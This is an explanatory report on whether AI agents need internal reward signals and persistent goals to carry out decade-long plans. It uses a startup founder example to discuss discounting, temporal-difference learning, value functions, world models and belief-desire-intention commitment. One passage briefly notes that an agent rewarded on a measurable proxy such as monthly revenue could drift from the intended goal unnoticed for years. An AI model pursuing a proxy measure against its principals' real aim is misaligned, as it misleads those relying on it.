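# Whether AI Agents Need Persistent Intent and Internal Reward to Plan over Years

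## What reward, value, goal and intention mean

In artificial intelligence, long-horizon planning means choosing actions now for a result that may be months or years away. Researchers disagree about what a machine needs for this. Some conclude that it must produce its own signals of progress and keep its goal despite distractions. Others think that people, written instructions and stored plans can supply both the signals and the goal from outside. Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary, because psychologists, engineers and philosophers use the words reward, value, goal and intention to mean different things.

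In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, Dwarkesh Patel used a startup as the test case. The founder works for about ten years with no financial payoff and then, if all goes well, sells the company for a billion dollars. Patel asked how an AI might get the intermediate rewards that keep a human founder going.

Suppose a learner makes one decision a day for those ten years and adjusts its behaviour only according to the payment that immediately follows. The payment is zero on each of the first 3,649 days, so the learner has no reason to prefer hiring a good engineer to sleeping until noon. Small side payments make the problem worse. If consulting pays right away, the learner drifts into consulting and never builds the product. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the problem of delayed rewards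 and says that much of reinforcement learning aims to make learning efficient despite it.

### Reward and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The agent receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives a reward, which is a single number. The action also changes the situation, and the agent receives a new observation before acting again. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, so that it gets as much reward as it can over time.

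"Over time" needs a definition, and the usual one is a discounted sum:

return = r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor g is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step it lies in the future. If g is 0, only the immediate reward counts. In an example from Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), g is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. This gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner.

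Under this formula, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−g), which serves as a rough horizon. In the finance paper *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026), for example, an investor who rebalances daily with g = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 trading days, and one who rebalances weekly with g = 0.95 has a horizon of 20 weeks. Murphy's overview gives another interpretation, in which an agent with discount factor g behaves as if the interaction had a probability of 1−g of ending at each step, so it plans for a life of about 1/(1−g) steps. A reward's weight falls gradually with distance, so a reward one horizon away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, while one ten horizons away keeps less than a twenty-thousandth.

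The startup has one decision a day and one reward, for the sale, after 3,650 days, so on the first morning that reward has a weight of g to the power of 3,650.

| Discount factor g | Rough horizon | Weight of a reward 3,650 days away | A billion dollars counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 days | about 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | a hundred-thousandth of a cent |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days (under 3 years) | about 0.026 | $26 million |
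| 0.9999 | 10,000 days (27 years) | about 0.69 | $690 million |

A small difference in the discount factor can change which reward is worth more. At 0.99, one cent today is worth far more than the billion-dollar sale, but at 0.9999, the sale is worth more than almost anything else on offer.

The horizon is counted in steps, however, and steps can be any length. In Murphy's example, a controller that acts every tenth of a second with g = 0.95 has a horizon of about two seconds. If the founder made a decision every minute, around the clock, even a g of 0.9999 would reduce the sale's weight to about 10⁻²²⁸, and she would need a g of roughly 0.99999993 to bring it back to 0.69. If she made only one decision a year, a g of 0.99 would give the sale a weight of 0.90. With the same discount factor, an agent that takes longer steps therefore has a horizon that extends further into the future.

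A designer can set g to 1 for a task of known length. When a task may run forever, though, an undiscounted sum of rewards may grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds that a g below 1 gives strong guarantees that the standard calculations will converge. An alternative for endless tasks is to maximise the average reward per step. Discounting also has a practical use. The same action in the same situation can lead to very different futures, so returns summed over long stretches are noisy. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes discounting as a common way to reduce this noise, although it trains the agent on a slightly wrong objective. The resulting error can be serious because, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out, for every effective horizon there is a task that needs a longer one.

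A discount factor close to 1 keeps the founder's sale large in the sum, but the other 3,649 days still have no reward. When the money arrives, the learner has to judge thousands of decisions from one number, with no indication of which ones contributed to the sale.

The standard tool for handling long stretches without reward is the value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. A company with signed customers has a higher value than one without, even if neither has earned its founder anything yet. Reward is what the agent receives at a step, and value is a forecast, possibly wrong, of what it will receive from there on.

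### Three senses of internal reward

Textbook diagrams show reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent, which suggests that someone outside the agent provides it. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call that picture seriously misleading for anyone who wants to compare machines with animals, because all of an animal's reward signals originate inside the animal. The signal that brings a rat back to food, for example, comes from the rat's own neurons. Barto makes a matching point about machines. In the theory, the "agent" is only the component of a robot that learns from reward, and the "environment" is everything else, including the rest of the robot. In the founder's case, then, the reward signal is what her brain produces when she learns of the billion dollars, not the money itself.

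Here, "internal reward" means any reward signal computed inside the agent, and the interesting differences are in how the agent computes it. "Internal" cannot just mean "arising inside the body", because then every plan any animal ever carried out would have used internal reward, and the question would be settled by definition.

Some reward is built in, meaning that evolution or a designer fixes it before the agent learns anything. Food and pain are obvious examples, and curiosity seems to be another. Singh and colleagues collect evidence for this from animal psychology. Monkeys work for hours at mechanical puzzles with no other reward and press bars for a chance to look out of a window, and hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat. Two observations suggest that animals don't explore merely because they have learned to associate it with food. Children explore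 very soon after birth, before they have had time to learn such an association. The chance to explore also stays rewarding without being paired with food again, whereas a learned association fades unless something renews it. A programmer can build in a similar curiosity by rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, and Sutton told Patel that he would want part of an agent's reward to come from its growing understanding of its environment.

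Another kind of internal reward is a learned value. Barto describes agents with an adaptive critic, which learns to predict the return. When an action raises the prediction, the rise acts as a reward and strengthens the action, so the agent can learn before the task ends. Sutton gave the same answer to the startup question, and his temporal-difference (TD) learning is the usual way to train the critic. Psychologists call the animal counterpart secondary reinforcement.

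An agent can also reward itself for progress towards a goal that it or someone else has chosen. *Reinforcement Learning* defines this reward as 1 when the agent reaches the goal state and 0 otherwise, or, in a denser form, as a measure of how closely the current state resembles the goal. For example, if the state is an image and the goal is a sentence, a neural network can turn both into lists of numbers, and the program can compute how similar the lists are. The same state can produce a different reward when the goal changes. A built-in appetite, or a value learned for one fixed reward, cannot change with the goal in this way.

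A founder may have all of these at once, and they can diverge. Her pleasure in solving puzzles is built in and continues whether or not the company prospers. Her hopes rise when a large customer signs because of a learned value, which is her estimate of progress towards the eventual sale. If such customers turn out not to predict the sale, further experience should lower that estimate. Her satisfaction at reaching a hundred users by March comes from a target she set, and she will feel it when she meets the target even if a hundred users bring the sale no nearer.

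### Three senses of persistent intent

An agent has persistent intent when it keeps a goal over time without reconsidering it at every step, though it may change how it pursues it. For example, a founder who scraps her first product but keeps building the company has persistent intent. People who say that an agent has or lacks persistent intent may be referring to any of several properties.

People who say an agent has persistent intent may mean only that it has a stored goal, a record of what it is trying to achieve that lasts from one day to the next. A line in a text file would qualify, but it has no effect until something consults it.

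Or they may mean commitment, the degree to which an agent resists reconsidering a goal it has adopted. This is close to how philosophers of action distinguish intention from desire. A committed founder does not reconsider her whole career whenever she hears of a more fashionable market. But too much commitment keeps people in failing companies.

The remaining sense concerns only the agent's behavior. The AI-safety researcher Nate Soares, in his 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about feelings or other internal states. His example, adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a blender that spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. People might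 reasonably start to talk about that blender's goals, though nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. Soares treats the property as a matter of degree, and a chess program that wins however its opponent moves already has a little of it.

These properties can occur separately. A system that works out from scratch every morning what would be best, and always gets the same answer, steers steadily towards one outcome without any commitment. A stubborn but incompetent agent is strongly committed, but the first real obstacle stops it. Evidence that an agent has one of the three properties is therefore weak evidence about the others.

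### What a language-model agent is

Much of this report's argument concerns language-model agents. Each begins as a neural network that developers train on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. This stage is called pretraining. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as maths problems and programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is often an outcome reward, a single number given at the end of the attempt. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed. The agent works in steps. At each step, the model reads the text so far and adds to it, sometimes by calling a tool such as a web browser, whose output also joins the text. The context window limits how much text the model can take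 into account at once. A job that needs more text than fits depends on the harness, the software around the model, which stores plans and notes, supplies the tools and restarts the model with selected parts of the record.

The older vocabulary does not fit such an agent well. In reinforcement learning the reward defines the goal, but a language-model agent's goal is typically a sentence in its context window, and the agent may receive no reward signal while it works. Sutton denies that predicting the next token is a goal, because the predictor does not influence the tokens it receives. Patel replied that a model trained by reinforcement learning to be good at olympiad mathematics surely has the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton partly agreed, saying that such systems are in some way given the goal of finding a proof. But he thinks mathematics is a special case, because an agent can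 calculate the consequences of a mathematical move, whereas it has to learn the consequences of its actions in the empirical world.

### Where the disagreement lies

"Long plans need internal reward" can mean that no agent could carry one out without it, or only that agents do better with it. The strict version is hard to defend for a learner with unlimited attempts, which could in principle run the ten-year company over and over with g set to 1, average the final results and learn which policies work best. But two options a day for ten years make 2³⁶⁵⁰ possible courses of action, or about 10¹⁰⁹⁹. A learner that generalises between similar situations needs to try only a tiny fraction of them, but nobody can found even a hundred companies. For a bounded agent, one with limited foresight, memory or computing power, the useful question is how much an internal signal reduces the trials and computation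 needed, and whether anything else would reduce them as much.

An agent may also need reward to learn without needing it to act. A trained chess program can play a whole game without receiving any reward, because the reward already shaped its policy during training. If training could teach an agent everything that a ten-year project demands, the agent might not need reward during the project either. Sutton thinks that training cannot do this, because the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent in advance about the particular clients and colleagues it will meet on a job. An agent that must keep learning while it works needs some way to tell good steps from bad ones as it goes.

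Whether an agent has a persistent goal also depends on what counts as the agent. The language model alone retains nothing about a particular job from one session to the next. But the larger system of model, harness and files may hold one goal for as long as the files survive, much as a firm can pursue one product for thirty years while its entire staff turns over. Both descriptions are accurate, so a claim that "the agent" needs persistent intent has no definite meaning until its author specifies which one is meant. The distinction also matters in practice, because whoever controls a file can rewrite the goal written in it, whereas a goal spread through a network's weights can't be changed by editing a line of text.

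## The case that long plans need an internal reward

Richard Sutton likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In the September 2025 interview, he told Patel that without a goal there is "no sense of right or wrong or better or worse". In reinforcement learning, the right action is by definition the one that leads to reward. The reward can be for anything, such as winning games for a chess program or getting nuts for a squirrel.

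Sutton thinks language models lack any such standard. Their training text shows what a person did in some situation, as an example for the model to copy. When the model later answers a user, it gets no feedback about what the right answer would have been. He also doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal about the world.

Patel objected that a model will predict a user's reply if asked, and that a model working on a maths problem will sometimes write that its approach is wrong and start again. Sutton answered that a system which really predicts something can be surprised, and that a language model makes no adjustment when the user's reply is unexpected. Whether that is true depends on what counts as an adjustment, because the unexpected reply enters the context window and affects what the model writes next but doesn't change the weights. Sutton counts only a change in the weights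 as learning.

Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and his co-founder at the company Oak Lab, makes the same distinction in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He grants that new context changes the model's state, and he names an exception to the rule that weights stay fixed. As he understands it, the makers of the code editor Cursor update their completion model with batches of data from thousands of users.

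Even if Sutton is right that an agent needs a goal, a goal alone doesn't help much for the founder from the previous section, whose company pays nothing until she sells it after ten years. The goal defines success, but she won't find out whether she has achieved it until year ten.

### How a value function rewards progress

Sutton answered the startup question with the value function, which he explained using chess. A player wants to win but needs to learn from shorter-term events, such as taking an opponent's piece. Taking one raises her forecast of winning, and the increase immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. Similarly, a founder who makes progress comes to think the sale is more likely, and that change in belief rewards the steps along the way.

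Temporal-difference learning expresses this in two lines of arithmetic. V(now) is the value of the present situation, V(next) is the value of the next one, r is any reward received in between, and g is the discount factor. The learning rate, a, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each surprise moves the estimate.

TD error = r + g·V(next) − V(now)

new V(now) = V(now) + a × TD error

Suppose the sale is worth 100 and g is 1, so there is no discounting. On Monday the agent puts the company's chance of success at 2 per cent, so its situation has a value of 2. On Tuesday a large customer signs, and the chance rises to 5 per cent. No money has arrived, so r is 0, and the TD error is 0 + 5 − 2 = +3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent raises its estimate for situations like Monday's from 2 to 2.3. It also adjusts its policy to make Monday's action, perhaps a visit to the customer's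 office, more likely in similar situations. If the customer cancels on Wednesday and the chance falls to 4 per cent, the error is −1, and the agent adjusts its estimate and policy in the opposite direction.

If the agent doesn't change its estimates during the run, the TD errors from the first day to the last add up to the final payoff minus the first estimate, because the estimates in between cancel. The errors sum to 100 − 2 = 98 for a company that succeeds and to −2 for one that fails. If the 2 per cent was accurate, the average is 0.02 × 98 − 0.98 × 2 = 0. The value function therefore creates no extra reward, but it gives the agent information about the sale earlier and in stages. If the agent instead got a fixed bonus for each customer signed, it could gain reward by signing and losing the same customer every month. It can't gain reward by raising and lowering its estimate, because the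 two changes cancel.

A learned value can also favour a step that looks like a loss. Sutton admires how AlphaZero gives up chess pieces for a better position, even when the advantage takes a long time to show. Rewarding captures directly would have trained the program against such moves. A founder might similarly turn down profitable consulting work to finish the product.

### The first attempt

In the example, the agent already believed that a large customer raises the chance of a sale. An agent that starts with no beliefs has to learn this, and it learns slowly with one-step TD learning, the version described above.

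In this example, the company's life has five stages and every value starts at zero. Every company succeeds, the sale pays 100, and the learning rate is 0.5. The values change as follows.

| | Founding | Prototype | First customer | Profit | Offer to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After company 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| After company 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 75 |
| After company 3 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 50 | 87.5 |
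| After company 4 | 0 | 6.3 | 31.3 | 68.8 | 93.8 |
| After company 5 | 3.1 | 18.8 | 50 | 81.3 | 96.9 |

In the first company, every TD error before the sale is zero (0 + 0 − 0), so the agent builds a prototype, finds a customer and makes a profit without any internal signal that it is doing well. Only the last stage gains value. In the second company, some of that value moves back one stage, and it doesn't reach the founding stage until the fifth. If each stage lasted a day, the value of the first day would not change until the 3,650th company, after 36,500 years; with year-long stages, it would take ten companies and a century.

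The table also makes learning look faster than it would be, because every company in it succeeds. A failed company gives a reward of 0, which is what an agent with all its values at zero already expects, so the agent learns nothing from the failure. If 2 per cent of companies succeed, the agent will need fifty on average to reach its first success.

Other methods spread the credit faster. *Eligibility traces* (2019) describes a method in which the agent keeps a short-term memory of which parts of its value estimate it has recently used. Each use raises a number called a trace, which then fades, and a later TD error changes every part whose trace has not yet reached zero. If traces keep 99 per cent of their strength from one day to the next, the sale has almost no effect on the first year, since only about 10⁻¹⁶ of those traces remains. If they don't fade at all, the sale updates all 3,650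 days at once. This is the same as waiting for the final result and crediting everything that came before it, which is how the Go program AlphaGo learned, according to Sutton. A useless trade fair then gets as much credit as an excellent hire, and the agent would need to run more companies to tell them apart.

The first day can therefore gain value after one successful company instead of 3,650, but at least one is still needed. An agent carrying out a ten-year plan for the first time has not yet seen how such a plan ends, so TD learning can reward its progress only if its value estimates come from another source.

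### Values from other experience

People rarely start a long project without relevant experience. A first-time founder has usually held jobs, watched other firms fail and finished shorter projects, so she has some idea of which developments are promising. A machine could also bring values from earlier tasks, and if it can repeat a task easily, it can collect a lot of experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind mathematics program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

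Long projects take time to finish, which limits how many a value function can learn from. Nobody can generate a hundred million companies, for example. Silver and Sutton themselves observe that trials of a new drug can't be completed overnight, and they suggest that such delays may slow AI self-improvement.

In a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described how models train on hard problems with only an outcome reward. A model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before it submits a solution, and it learns nothing until then. The solution's score then becomes the training signal for every action. A value function would let the model learn sooner. If it spends a thousand steps on one approach to a proof and then concludes that the approach is unpromising, training could immediately use that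 conclusion to discourage the choice it made a thousand steps earlier.

Citing the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model, Patel suggested that so many attempts are possible that it may be hard to learn how good a half-finished one is. This may be especially hard in programming, where people often pursue a wrong idea and then go back. Sutskever called this doubt a lack of faith in deep learning and said he fully expected developers to use value functions. He offered no experiment to support the prediction. Later he qualified the claim, saying that anything you can do with a value function, you can do without one, "just more slowly".

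On this view, long plans are possible without an internal reward, but learning is less efficient. Slower learning matters little in mathematics, where a developer can pay for more attempts. In a project that an agent will carry out only once, the agent may not learn what it needed to know until the project is over. Even then, the value function helps only if it has learned something relevant from other tasks.

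Sutton and Sutskever both doubt that current systems generalise well. Sutton told Patel that the field has no good methods for making a network generalise from one situation to another, and that the networks that do so well have been fiddled with by researchers until they did. Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving olympiad problems. Sutton replied that their success is hard to interpret because nobody knows what was in their training data. Sutskever, who is much more hopeful about deep learning, said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem.

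If they are right, adding a TD rule to a present-day agent would not be enough for a ten-year plan. The agent's forecasts would be poor, so the rule would reward the wrong steps. For instance, the agent might treat a burst of press coverage as great progress because coverage came before success in some unrelated business.

### Values from a model of the world

An agent could also try out its plan in imagination. Sutton's design for an agent has a place for this. He described four parts to Patel:

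- The policy determines what the agent does in the situation it is in.
- The value function, which TD learning trains, produces a number for how well things are going. The agent adjusts its policy as the number rises or falls.
- Perception builds the agent's representation of where it is now.
- The transition model predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action. It covers physics and also more abstract matters, such as how to travel from California to Edmonton for an interview.

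He brought up the four parts in reply to an objection about information. Patel had pointed out that a new employee becomes useful by absorbing a great deal about clients' preferences and how the company works, and asked whether a procedure like TD learning could take in that much. The arithmetic supports his doubt where the final reward is concerned. After ten years of work, a yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information, the same as a coin toss, and only about 0.14 bits on average if everyone knows that 98 per cent of companies fail.

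Sutton agreed that reward is too small to account for everything an agent has to learn, but said it doesn't need to, because the agent learns its transition model from sensation, by doing things and seeing what happens. An employee, for example, can learn that a client hates phone calls by calling him once and hearing his tone of voice, without being paid a bonus. Sutton called reward a small but crucial part of the model.

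This is a good answer to the objection, but it narrows the role of reward. Most of an agent's knowledge could then come from prediction, without any reward, and the agent would need reward only to rank the outcomes it can foresee. Language models also learn by prediction, but Sutton objects that they predict what people write. He wants an agent to predict the consequences of its own actions.

With a good enough model, an agent could simulate the five companies in the table overnight and start the real one with sensible values. It could also use the model to compare actions directly. In an example from Silver and Sutton, a health assistant deciding whether to recommend a gym or a podcast uses its model to predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep.

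In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun (2022), then at Meta, proposes an agent built around this kind of planning. Its cost module gives each situation a single number for the agent's discomfort, so low cost corresponds to high reward. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the resulting situations, the cost module scores them, and the actor searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) adds that the agent can use the sequences it finds to train a policy, which can then act without planning each time. The agent uses this internal signal to choose between imagined futures before it acts, whereas Sutton's TD error comes after an action and changes what the agent will do next time.

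A model that predicts only the next six months can't predict whether the company will sell in ten years. The agent also needs an estimate of the cost or reward beyond the last step the model predicts. LeCun's design uses a critic for this, a trainable module that predicts future cost, and his slides describe it as equivalent to the critic in reinforcement learning. But the critic has to learn from outcomes, so the shortage of finished ten-year projects affects his design too.

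The model is also hard to learn. In the 2026 conversation with Sequoia Capital, Javed said that no system learns a model and plans with it using abstractions it has discovered for itself. This narrowed a claim Sutton had just made, that their field had no instances of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. Sutton said AlphaGo could plan because programmers already knew the rules of Go. His broader claim is too strong, because MuZero, which his own essay with Silver cites, mastered Atari games, Go and chess by planning with a model it had learned. Javed's version is more relevant to a founder, who thinks in terms of hiring a sales team or entering a new market. A model that predicts the next second of her day would not help her plan those.

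The agent also has to keep its model up to date for ten years. Sutton wants new knowledge to go into the weights, but updating a network with one new example at a time can destroy what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. He calls the problem "totally curable" and proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change, and continually adding units with random weights that the network can use for new learning. Sutton and Javed hope to get this working over the next couple of years, so the agent Sutton describes is still partly a research plan. Javed doubts that anyone could simply apply the method to an existing language model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning.

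### Values that are built in

Evolution or a designer can give an agent a signal that guides it from the start. In LeCun's design, this signal is the intrinsic cost, which makes up the cost module together with a critic. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, designers fix the intrinsic cost in advance and training can't change it. It measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of a behavioural constraint, and the critic learns to predict it. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to pain and hunger, and the critic's predictions to fear and elation. He concludes that agents of this kind will inevitably have some equivalent of emotions.

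Sutskever made a similar connection in conversation with Patel, citing a medical case he had read about. A man lost his capacity for emotion after a stroke or an accident. He remained articulate and did well on tests and small puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made very bad financial decisions. Patel suggested that the man had lost something like a value function, and Sutskever agreed. He proposed that evolution hard-coded emotions that shape people's value functions, and that these emotions still work in a world very different from the one they evolved in because they are simple, though they can mislead people, as hunger does when food is abundant. He also said that teenagers learn to drive quickly because their value function lets them sense from the start how badly they are driving, so they can correct themselves without a teacher.

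The medical case is weak evidence about long plans. It concerns one patient, recalled in conversation, and the injury may have damaged more than his emotions. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a commentary, draws nearly the opposite lesson from it, that evolution is robust, because in many ways the man remained fine without emotions. If Sutskever's account is accurate, the case does support Sutton's first claim, because it shows that someone can reason well and still be unable to choose if nothing makes one option feel better than another. But the man had trouble with socks as well as with his finances, so the case is little evidence about ten-year projects in particular. Sutskever thought a model might acquire the same ability from pretraining, but he wasn't sure.

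A built-in signal is also limited, because evolution did not prepare anyone for software companies. A founder's pleasure at winning approval may keep her working in the first year, but it is little help in predicting whether the company will sell, which she still has to learn to do.

LeCun's paper sets out a position and reports no experiments with the full design. His well-known claim that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, even if true, would not show that a capable agent needs a built-in cost, because language models could fail for many other reasons.

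### Rewards from measurements in the world

In their essay, Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, suggest another way to deal with late rewards, using signals that arrive sooner. They want agents to have streams of experience that last months or years, and to pursue goals for which a single step may bring no immediate benefit or even do harm. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels, sales or a user's resting heart rate.

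Silver and Sutton contrast grounded rewards with human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good before seeing its results. An expert might score a cake recipe by reading it, whereas a grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake. If experts score the actions, the agent can't discover a strategy that they underrate. Silver and Sutton add that training language models on human preferences bypassed the need for value functions, because human judgements replaced the machine's own estimates.

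Accepting that an agent needs an internal reward does not commit anyone to letting it choose its own goals, because the user can still choose them. In one version, the agent uses a neural network to turn its interactions with the user and the environment into a single number, the reward. For a user who asks to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction helps to correct the network over time.

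For the startup, a grounded reward might be monthly revenue, which would give the agent 120 rewards over the ten years instead of one. But revenue is a different goal from the sale, and an agent trained to increase it might drift into consulting. TD learning avoids this in principle because it keeps the sale as the goal and learns to predict whether it will happen. Silver and Sutton accept that their approach can't guarantee perfect alignment, and they rely on users to notice when a measure is misdirecting the agent, which may take years in a ten-year project.

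They don't expect measurements to replace value functions. Their list of remaining work includes better ways to estimate values from long streams whose outcomes have not yet arrived, which is the same problem the founder faces.

An adjustable reward also makes that problem harder. Suppose the user asks for growth and then, in year four, for profit. The agent has spent three years learning that a hundred thousand free users predict high reward, but under the new reward those users may mostly add hosting costs. The agent has to revise its estimates with only seven years left, and each further change of target would make more of what it has learned out of date.

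## The case that long plans need a goal the agent will not drop

A founder who can accurately forecast the sale of her company may still quit in her third year after one bad month. Good forecasts help her choose between steps towards the sale, but they don't make her keep pursuing it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that people manage long projects partly through intention, a state of mind that is neither a belief nor a desire. Computer scientists soon formalized his account in logic and then built software based on it.

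### What an intention does

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. He gives two reasons. People may have little time to think when they need to act, so deciding in advance lets them base later actions on careful thought. They also need to coordinate their own activities and to coordinate with each other.

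His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he has decided, he stops asking whether to fly on Sunday. He now has to work out how to get to the airport, and the decision also limits his options. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he doesn't consider it. He weighs speed and convenience against cost only for a taxi or a bus after the meeting.

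If he reconsidered his decision about Sunday whenever he learned something new, his wife could not rely on meeting his flight, and he would have to repeat the thinking that the decision was supposed to save. Bratman therefore includes resistance to reconsideration in his definition of an intention. He contrasts this with a remark by the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an interim report and said that a person has no general reason to act on it if he turns out to be wrong about the situation.

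Some news forces a person to reconsider a plan, such as news that he can't carry it out. Other news gives him another reason to go ahead. The difficult cases are in between. In one of Bratman's examples, a man has decided to go to the theatre, and on the way he hears about a string quartet concert. He might prefer the concert if he thought about it, but reconsidering takes time and effort, especially if he has arranged other plans around the theatre.

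Suppose the founder hears about a promising new market, and a proper comparison with her present one would take two weeks. If switching would gain her the equivalent of one week's work, she does better to ignore the news, even though she would have switched if she had looked into it. But she can't know the size of the gain without making the comparison. Bratman answers that people rarely deliberate about whether to deliberate, and rely on habits instead. On his account, it can be reasonable to continue with a plan that you would have dropped if you had reconsidered it, because the habit of not reconsidering gives good results in the long run.

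### Keeping a goal until it is achieved or impossible

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave commitment a formal definition. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), specify how committed an agent is by stating the conditions under which it can drop its goal. A page from a 1994 survey of agent theories, *Cohen and Levesque*, puts their central definition in ordinary language. An agent has a persistent goal that something be true if it meets these conditions:

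- It has the goal that the thing will eventually be true, and it believes that the thing is not true yet.
- It will not drop the goal until it believes either that the thing has come true or that it never will.

An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal to have done the action and to have believed, just beforehand, that it was about to do it. Doing the action by accident would not meet this goal.

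A founder with a persistent goal of selling her company can't give it up just because she is tired or has been offered a better job. She can stop only when she believes that she has sold the company or that she never will. This means she is free to stop if she wrongly concludes that nobody will ever buy it, and she may go on indefinitely if she wrongly believes that someone still might.

In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* (1991), the computer scientist Munindar Singh objects that the definition is too strong. His example is Joe, who intends to go to Mars and then realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. Joe hasn't been to Mars and could still get there, so by the definition he has to keep the goal. Cohen and Levesque also let an agent drop a goal when its reason for adopting it no longer holds, but Singh points out that Joe's reason, wanting to be in the history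 books as a pioneer, may still hold.

Singh argues against an obvious fix, which is to let an agent drop any goal that has come to require too much effort. He says this makes intentions redundant, because an agent that checks at every moment whether its goal is still worth pursuing could just do whatever is best at that moment. He proposes instead that an agent decide how much effort a goal is worth when it adopts the goal. The agent then doesn't need to reconsider until it has put in well over that amount or has run out of easy, low-risk things to try.

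If the founder decides that the sale is worth six years of work, she can stop worrying about the question for six years. This budget works well for ordinary setbacks but badly for large surprises. For example, a competitor might start giving her product away in year two, when she still has most of her budget left.

### The belief-desire-intention design

Programmers used these ideas in a family of designs called belief-desire-intention, or BDI. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, a panel discussion by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, explains what each part is for. Beliefs are the program's record of the world, including things it can't currently observe. Desires, or goals, are the end states it is supposed to bring about. Georgeff points out that conventional software runs each subroutine with no memory of why, so it can't recover from a failure unless a programmer has planned for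 that failure. A traveller who misses a train can recover because she knows where she is and remembers where she wants to go.

Intentions are the plans the program has committed to. Georgeff introduces them by asking what an agent should do when the world changes slightly after the agent has chosen a plan. An agent following classical decision theory would replan every time, while conventional software would carry on with the original plan. A BDI agent keeps its plan but reconsiders it at important moments. In simulations, the best amount of commitment has depended on how quickly the world changes. The agent also keeps a library of ready-made plans, so it doesn't have to work out each one from first principles.

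Bratman helped design one of these systems with David Israel and Martha Pollack. Cariani describes how it works in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*. The agent starts with a partial plan and looks for options that would fill it in. A filter discards any option that conflicts with the plan. The agent then deliberates about the rest and adds its choice to the plan as a new intention. A separate component, the filter override, can restore a discarded option that looks unusually good.

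In Cariani's example, someone has bought train tickets and booked a hotel for a trip to a Broadway musical when a favourite artist announces a show near Washington. The filter would discard the show because it conflicts with the trip. The override can send it to deliberation anyway, and the agent may still decide on Broadway. The override has to take much less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. A test that takes so little effort will sometimes give the wrong answer. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. The founder, for example, can see that a job pays five times her salary without working out everything else that would change if she took it.

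How readily a BDI agent gives up is a matter of design. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three commitment strategies:

| Strategy | The agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, or until |
|---|---|
| Blind | (no other exit) |
| Single-minded | it no longer believes that success is possible |
| Open-minded | success is no longer one of its goals |

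Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that it has succeeded. This is a weaker argument for commitment than it sounds, because the proof depends on the axiom that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent can drop an intention only by believing that it has succeeded, so it must eventually believe this. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They then prove a more useful theorem about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends and whose expectation of success survives each action. They consider the second condition reasonable "in a world free of surprises", but ten years in business would include surprises.

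The logic therefore defines commitment precisely but does not show that committed agents achieve more. Software built on the design has done useful work, including fault diagnosis for the space shuttle and the control of factory processes. But these monitoring and control jobs provide little evidence about holding one goal for a decade. Rao and Georgeff (1995) also wrote in *BDI Agents* that the theory and the software had developed with little or no connection.

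### Which agents gain from commitment

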